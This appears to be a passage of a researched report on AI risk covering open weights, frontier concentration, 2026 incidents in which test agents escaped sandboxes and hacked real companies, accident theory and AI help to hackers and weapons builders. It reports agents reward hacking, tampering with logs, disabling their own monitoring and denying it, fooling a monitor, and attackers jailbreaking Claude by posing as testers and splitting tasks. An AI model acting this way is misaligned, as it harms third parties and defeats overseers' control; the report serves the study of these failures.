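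Barak doesn't think developers can prevent a seizure of power by giving AI a good character. He would not want an AI to decide for itself to leak classified documents, and an AI inside a secret facility would know too little about the outside world to recognise a coup. He would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens their own strong AI. An AI can read every document an agency produces, and its operators could show it secrets that no human inspector may see, then erase its memory. But the agency would have to let the inspectors' AI in, and a government trying to seize power would refuse.

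Barak also describes how restriction could lead to war. In his scenario, the US government panics after a moderately serious terrorist attack involving AI and bars new models from general release. American companies then use their best AI only for research and national security, China starts its own secret programme, and each side hears rumours about the other. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. He offers this only as a rough outline, and every step is uncertain, but it shows how a rule against misuse could create the secrecy and fear that drive a race.

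Despite these views, he thinks a verified pause in AI development should be among the options, and he finds it plausible that a pause would let safety research catch up. But he worries that it could protect today's leading companies from new competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had nuclear weapons. He also worries that companies forbidden to train new models might compete even more fiercely to sell their existing ones.

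### The dispute over open weights

Open weights go further than wide access, because users get the model itself. In 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, and said it supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. After the letter, Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, this time taking a neutral position.

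He explained that his 2015 objection came from a mistaken picture of AI. He and others had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had them could be a frontier developer. In fact, people who download a model can use it and change its behaviour, but they lack the computing power to push it beyond the frontier. Open weights therefore produce far fewer Dr. Amorals than he had feared, but they still help Dr. Evil, since anyone can retrain an open model to hack.

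Alexander now sees a benefit of open-weight AI that he made fun of in 2015. If AI becomes essential to everything people do, he argues, those who own a copy will be like free farmers, and those who rent it on a company's terms will be more like serfs. He doubts that open weights can last but is willing to wait and see. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead, so if their developers have them under control, those models could be used to prepare for what open models will be able to do.

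He also expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He predicts that governments will then panic and ban everything. He thinks AI safety advocates should save their influence for the danger of an AI takeover, which he expects to give no such warning. He is neutral partly because he thinks a campaign against open weights would fail and use up goodwill.

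Alexander admits that the first attack might not be small. Bioterrorism is rare and AI improves fast, so there may be no attempt while AI is only slightly useful. A ban after the first attack could also come too late, because it could stop only the next release, and the model used in that attack would remain available for a second. Waiting for an attack before imposing a ban is reasonable for hacking, which happens constantly and usually causes repairable damage, but it is much riskier for biology.

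### How concentrated development is now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its figures from late May 2026 include these models:

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
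| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |

Four American companies were within about four points of one another, and their ranges overlap so much that their order means little. Epoch AI equates eight points with about four months of progress, so the four were within about two months of one another. On a different index in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. The world therefore has roughly three to six frontier developers, depending on the cutoff.

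The leading AI model is usually overtaken within months. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after the model's release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These changes are reassuring for anyone who fears exclusive access, but they somewhat overstate the competition between companies, because a model can lose its place to a newer one from the same company. The index also can't include models that companies keep to themselves, which are the ones an insider would use.

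The companies are much less varied in nationality. Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Several companies can check one another's executives, but they offer much less protection against a president who tries to seize power, because they all answer to the same government.

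Open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, both shorter than Alexander's six. The gap is wider for hacking and related skills, at six to seven months in October 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open model on that measure, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could still turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

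## What developers' mistakes so far show

In one of the best-documented mistakes in AI development, a reversed reward trained an OpenAI model overnight to write obscene text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) explains how it happened. The researchers were training a language model to continue passages of text in ways that people liked. People compared sample continuations, and a second model learned to predict which ones they would prefer. Its prediction, *r*, served as the reward. To keep the text readable, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting from ordinary language, so training maximised *r* − *βK*, where *K* measures the drift and *β* sets the penalty's weight.

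While tidying the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the whole reward formula and also, separately, the sign of the penalty within it. The penalty's two reversals cancelled out, so training in effect maximised −*r* − *βK*. Reversing only the whole formula would have given −*r* + *βK*, which rewards drift and would normally have produced gibberish. With the penalty still working, the model learned to write fluent English that people would dislike as much as possible. The researchers had told their human raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else.

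The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The mistake did no lasting harm, because they had not released the model and could correct the code. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the raters could have ended the run early if they had had something like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. That precaution was decades old, so the mistake was avoidable. In 2026 some OpenAI staff did notice a problem while it was happening and had the power to stop it.

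### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that it did not intend to release. The models ran as agents inside sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking.

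OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the problems themselves, but they went looking for the answers. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service and guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the company's systems using security flaws and login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They gained administrator-level control over part of those systems and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) adds that the agents also breached a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company.

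The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked it whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about activity in its own systems and a week after the break-in had ended.

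Warning signs had been appearing for two months. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the internal service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The managers handling incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other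 Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" such signs.

OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend a total of six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the improvised message board. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

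Part of the explanation is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its creators had already said that some might have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The model's training had also rewarded it for getting around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common as training went on. As with the reversed sign in 2019, the reward encouraged behaviour that nobody wanted, this time because the scoring program gave successful cheats the same credit as honest solutions.

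The attack was largely an avoidable mistake, although OpenAI attributes it to a rare and unexpected combination of events. That description fits the escape, since nobody at the company knew about the flaw the agents used. But OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June without knowing about the flaw, or kept it switched off on 7 July until it understood what the agents had been doing. It also already had programs that read its internal coding agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had mostly not applied them to research like this. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

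### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for anything similar. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, and the company later found a fourth that its search had missed. In each, a Claude model was playing "capture the flag", an exercise that involves breaking into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieving a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had left a connection open.

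| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs, and got into a database | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
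| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the company was real |

The fourth incident, with Opus 4.6, happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The oldest of the other three happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three companies in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the break-in. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular stopped any of those three attacks while it was happening. The public software library where Mythos 5 had uploaded the malicious software removed it automatically after about an hour.

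Anthropic says checking the connections before the tests and monitoring them live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Checking that a test environment is really sealed is a basic precaution, so this is an even clearer case of an avoidable mistake than the Hugging Face attack.

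In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had false information and had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, arguably reasonably. It later withdrew that judgement. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence, and making the surroundings look more real hardly changed what the model did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the exercise were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it carry on with the task.

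A developer error and misalignment both contributed to these incidents. Closing the connection would have protected the companies, but Anthropic might not have discovered how reckless its model was. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no proper solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

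### How one contractor links several cases

Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company, also worked for Anthropic's competitors. On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model had then exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Irregular's spokesperson called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*).

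OpenAI had a case much like the Opus 4.7 incident, separate from the Hugging Face attack. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026), the model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target in one of Irregular's exercises. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used the same exercise.

Including Anthropic's four, there are six known incidents at three competing developers in test environments run by one contractor. They are a small example of common-cause failure, and there may be more cases. Martin (2026) asked Irregular whether the problem had affected other clients, but its spokesperson would not go into detail (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular's own account, published on 14 August, didn't say how many of its tests had ended in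 real attacks, as The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) pointed out.

Irregular's mistake doesn't explain everything that went wrong that summer. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating the incidents as one repeated failure. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment on their way to Hugging Face, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open. At Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, the list of connections that a model could use was too broad. Checking the settings carefully would probably have caught the open connection and the broad list, but it would not have revealed a flaw that nobody knew about.

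Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is closed, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. Testers should also check that each task has a solution, and monitor the model's reasoning and actions while it works. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that no connection exists. If that claim is false, the model may assume that whatever it finds is part of the exercise, but an instruction still applies when someone has left a connection open.

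### Incidents that came to light in the autumn

Many more incidents became public from September onwards. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's public list of incidents had grown to 19 by October. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent some of the money in it on something it needed for a task. It had considered whether it had permission, but reasoned that the owner had probably abandoned the money or that somebody would steal it anyway. In another, a model got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second AI model marking the work did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour.

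OpenAI has admitted that its agents interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that Australia began a forensic investigation after an agent read nonpublic files on an internal government server and wrote files to it. Researchers at Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, found signs of crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

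Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never passed it on. In a more worrying case, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model invented identities to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the model very hard to divert, even after the company had told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

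In early October, agents doing routine coding work at OpenAI disabled some of the company's safety monitoring, and one of them denied it, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Researchers outside the large developers made mistakes too. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, citing the technology site BleepingComputer, describes an experiment by Trajectory Labs with agents that it said were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Trajectory Labs gave the agents an impossible task, to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, which owns the set of problems, for administrators' credentials and private records. Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model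 the agents used. The researchers, not Google, made this mistake, and they could easily have avoided it, because OpenAI had explained in August how impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

The total number of incidents is hard to establish. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures can't be compared directly because an "incident" can be anything from a blocked connection to a stolen database.

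Most of the incidents on OpenAI's list happened in May or June, before the Hugging Face attack, but the company found or published them months later, so the announcements also make it look as though agents got much worse in the autumn. These incidents show how poor OpenAI's monitoring had been, but they don't show that its repairs failed. The October incidents are better evidence of whether the repairs worked, because they happened after OpenAI had promised stricter controls.

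### Whether such accidents are avoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, not because they happen often. Such systems are *complex*, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene.

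Perrow thought such systems were nearly impossible to manage well, because their complexity requires operators to be free to investigate and improvise, while their tight coupling leaves no time for improvisation and requires strict central procedures. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the others in unexpected ways.

The Hugging Face attack fits much of this description. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but the agents could influence one another through a service they all used. That service was partly a safety measure, because it let agents obtain software without contacting the internet directly. The test was also for safety, and OpenAI had turned off other safeguards to make it informative.

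But the system was not tightly coupled. OpenAI had 11 days between the alarm on 27 June and the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, and about six weeks from the first warning in May. A reactor operator may have only minutes to respond. Perrow's theory therefore explains the failure to foresee the agents' cooperation better than the failure to stop it. Future systems could be tightly coupled if their agents do in an hour what these agents did in days.

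Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous and complicated operations with remarkably few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land planes in quick succession. Crews train constantly, several people watch for the same danger, and authority shifts to whoever knows most about the immediate problem. Any sailor on deck who sees a serious danger, however junior, must stop flight operations without first asking a superior.

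On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had an alarm and knew which test had caused it, but they let the test continue. The crew of a well-run carrier would stop first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. The company expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm from its monitors is false.

Navies have operated aircraft carriers for about a century, and their crews know what a normal landing looks like. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may do things that no earlier one could, so a routine that was safe with one model may not be safe with the next. High-reliability organisations also need leaders who will give up speed for safety, and competition makes that harder.

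Anthropic's experience suggests that these practices help but are hard to apply everywhere. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. To find out what such faults do, it trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on, or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's ordinary models did, so the company's precautions probably prevented something worse. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the company watched its contractors' tests much less closely than its own training.

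Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside draw on both theories in their overview's chapter on organisational risks. They begin with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed seven people, though nobody at NASA meant any harm. They accept Perrow's view that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid, and add that engineers understand rockets and nuclear reactors much better than anyone understands AI. They still recommend many of the habits of high-reliability organisations, such as encouraging staff to question decisions and report problems. They would also require developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it, rather than require critics to prove that it is dangerous.

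Hendrycks and colleagues also use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If three independent safeguards each miss one fault in ten, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. With a single safeguard, one in ten gets through, and Anthropic admitted to relying largely on one. The chapter also recommends loose coupling, which answers part of Perrow's argument because engineers who can't foresee every interaction can still build in delays and barriers that give people time to respond.

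Developers could have avoided most of the individual mistakes of 2026, but they run so many agents that they are unlikely to avoid every mistake. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 attacks. Better precautions would lower the rate, but developers are also running more agents, and more capable ones.

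### Reassuring and worrying readings of the record

There are good reasons to find this record reassuring. No one is known to have died in any of these incidents, and the victims could replace stolen credentials and repair their systems. The agents in the worst cases acted recklessly, but they were trying to complete the tasks they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had any other aims.

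Developers also gave up time and money in response. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model involved in the attack. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. A company that thought only about beating its competitors would not have done that. The companies also published long accounts of their failures, which helps others avoid the same mistakes.

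The models may also be improving. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is also a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

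These cases can also be read in a more worrying way, because the developer's own monitoring did not end any of the attacks in time. Hugging Face ended the largest one, an automatic scan removed the malicious software, and a spam filter caught the false murder tip. Anthropic's research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic reran that case, the model usually continued. People recovered because the agents were not capable enough to defeat ordinary defences or hide what they had done, and developers are working hard to make agents more capable.

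Better monitoring may still miss dangerous behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, its new programs for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But another kind of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning and actions afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight in that incident, and a model that was trying might be much harder to catch.

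In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Several smaller warnings followed within months, which counts against that possibility so far. These incidents can't show whether people could recover from the first serious mistake with a far more capable system, because none of the agents came close to having that much power.

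Developers' mistakes so far can show whether developers find and remove the causes. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found in early July, but the agents got out again within days because it had not dealt with their habit of looking for a way out. Blocking one route to the internet is much easier than changing what a model has learned to do. METR therefore wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it and to check whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic allows eight weeks, which can be extended, compared with the six days its investigators had at OpenAI.

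## How far AI has helped deliberate attackers

Spies and criminals already use AI to break into computer networks. It is much less clear whether AI has brought anyone closer to killing large numbers of people. The evidence comes from tests of what models can do, experiments on what people can do with a model's help, and AI companies' investigations of customers who misuse their products. The results sometimes conflict. In biology, models have outscored experts on tests, but in a 2025 laboratory trial they gave beginners little measurable help.

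### Attacks on computer networks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a hacking group it named GTG-1002 was using its programming tool Claude Code for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

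Human operators chose the targets and approved the main stages of each attack. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves.

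Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. If so, and if the AI's work was as good as a person's, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many attacks. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. The group was also well funded and well organised. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets it would have got into without Claude.

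Some outside security researchers doubted the 80–90% figure when it came out. Anthropic had based it on its own records of how the group used Claude, and had not published technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have helped others look for the same attack.

By 2026 criminals and lone hackers were using similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, Russian spies had agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but this method makes that much less useful.

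Anthropic thinks investigators can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack came from a sophisticated group. It also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for how well they coordinate AI systems rather than for their technical skill. This fits the prediction by Brundage and colleagues that AI would let more people carry out a given attack. But Anthropic sees only the attackers it catches among its own customers, and it chose to publish its most notable cases.

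The victims of these attacks lost money, secrets and private data. Hackers who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes. Even if they could, this would fall far short of a catastrophe.

### What models can do in hacking tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the next month, reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version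 also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

Both networks are easier targets than a well-protected company. They have no active defenders or security software, the model starts with access to the network, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against good defences. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other companies, though no one intended them to, partly answered this question, because those companies had real defences.

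OpenAI thinks its best model can defeat strong defences too. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

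In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the computer. Irregular, the outside contractor whose test environments had let several models loose on the internet, tested Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a success rate of 63% on tasks the company rated easy, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on easy tasks doesn't establish that Astra is Critical, but it shows that the improvement is not confined to OpenAI's own tests.

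OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people who defend computer systems. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone who tried eight different tricks would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also runs separate programs that detect dangerous requests and watches suspicious accounts more closely.

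Restrictions on Astra don't affect models that people can download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A full attempt at the 32-step network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested.

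If that gap stayed the same, open models would match the first version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. When AISI and its American counterpart tested a newer open model, Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months. Defenders therefore seem to have months, and probably not years, to prepare for each advance.

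### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models also outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment has failed. But testing a model's answers doesn't show whether a beginner could use them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helped people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block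 dangerous requests. Everyone had access to a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to measure AI's effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

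There were some signs that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei has suggested that AI may already have doubled or tripled the chance of success in some areas of bioweapons work. A doubling is within the 95% range and a tripling is above it, though he may have had newer models or other tasks in mind.

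The effect was small partly because the models often made mistakes. They recommended incorrect materials and DNA sequences for one of the main tasks, and participants didn't know enough to correct them. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, and participants with AI considered it less useful as the weeks went by.

The result surprised experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected predictions of it from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

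The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about newer models, or about what a trained group could do in a year. In one respect, the trial made the task easier than it would be for a terrorist, who would first have to find a laboratory and materials.

### Scientists and weapons engineers who used Claude

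Skilled people could be more dangerous than beginners because they might create a new weapon rather than copy a known one. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Its safeguards for those models therefore aimed mostly to stop beginners from recreating known weapons. Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance for its current models, and it placed tighter restrictions on Claude Fable 5 as a precaution. This change reflects uncertain evidence, not a finding that its models can help design a new weapon.

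Anthropic also describes five cases in which working biologists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. One biologist planned research on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but had to use Anthropic's weakest models because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Another had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application, in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not claim that the biologists intended harm, and their research could also lead to vaccines and treatments. It treats the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states routinely evade its controls, but not as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

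The filters were less effective when the substances were new. They allowed most of the work in two projects on toxins and venoms because the new compounds could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify a user's purpose in such technical work, and that the company needs to check who its users are. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context, although vetting users is one way to supply that context.

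The intent was much clearer in some cases involving conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. The people in these weapons cases already had the hardware and knew how it worked, so Claude probably saved them labour more than it gave them an entirely new ability.

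### How likely an AI-assisted epidemic is

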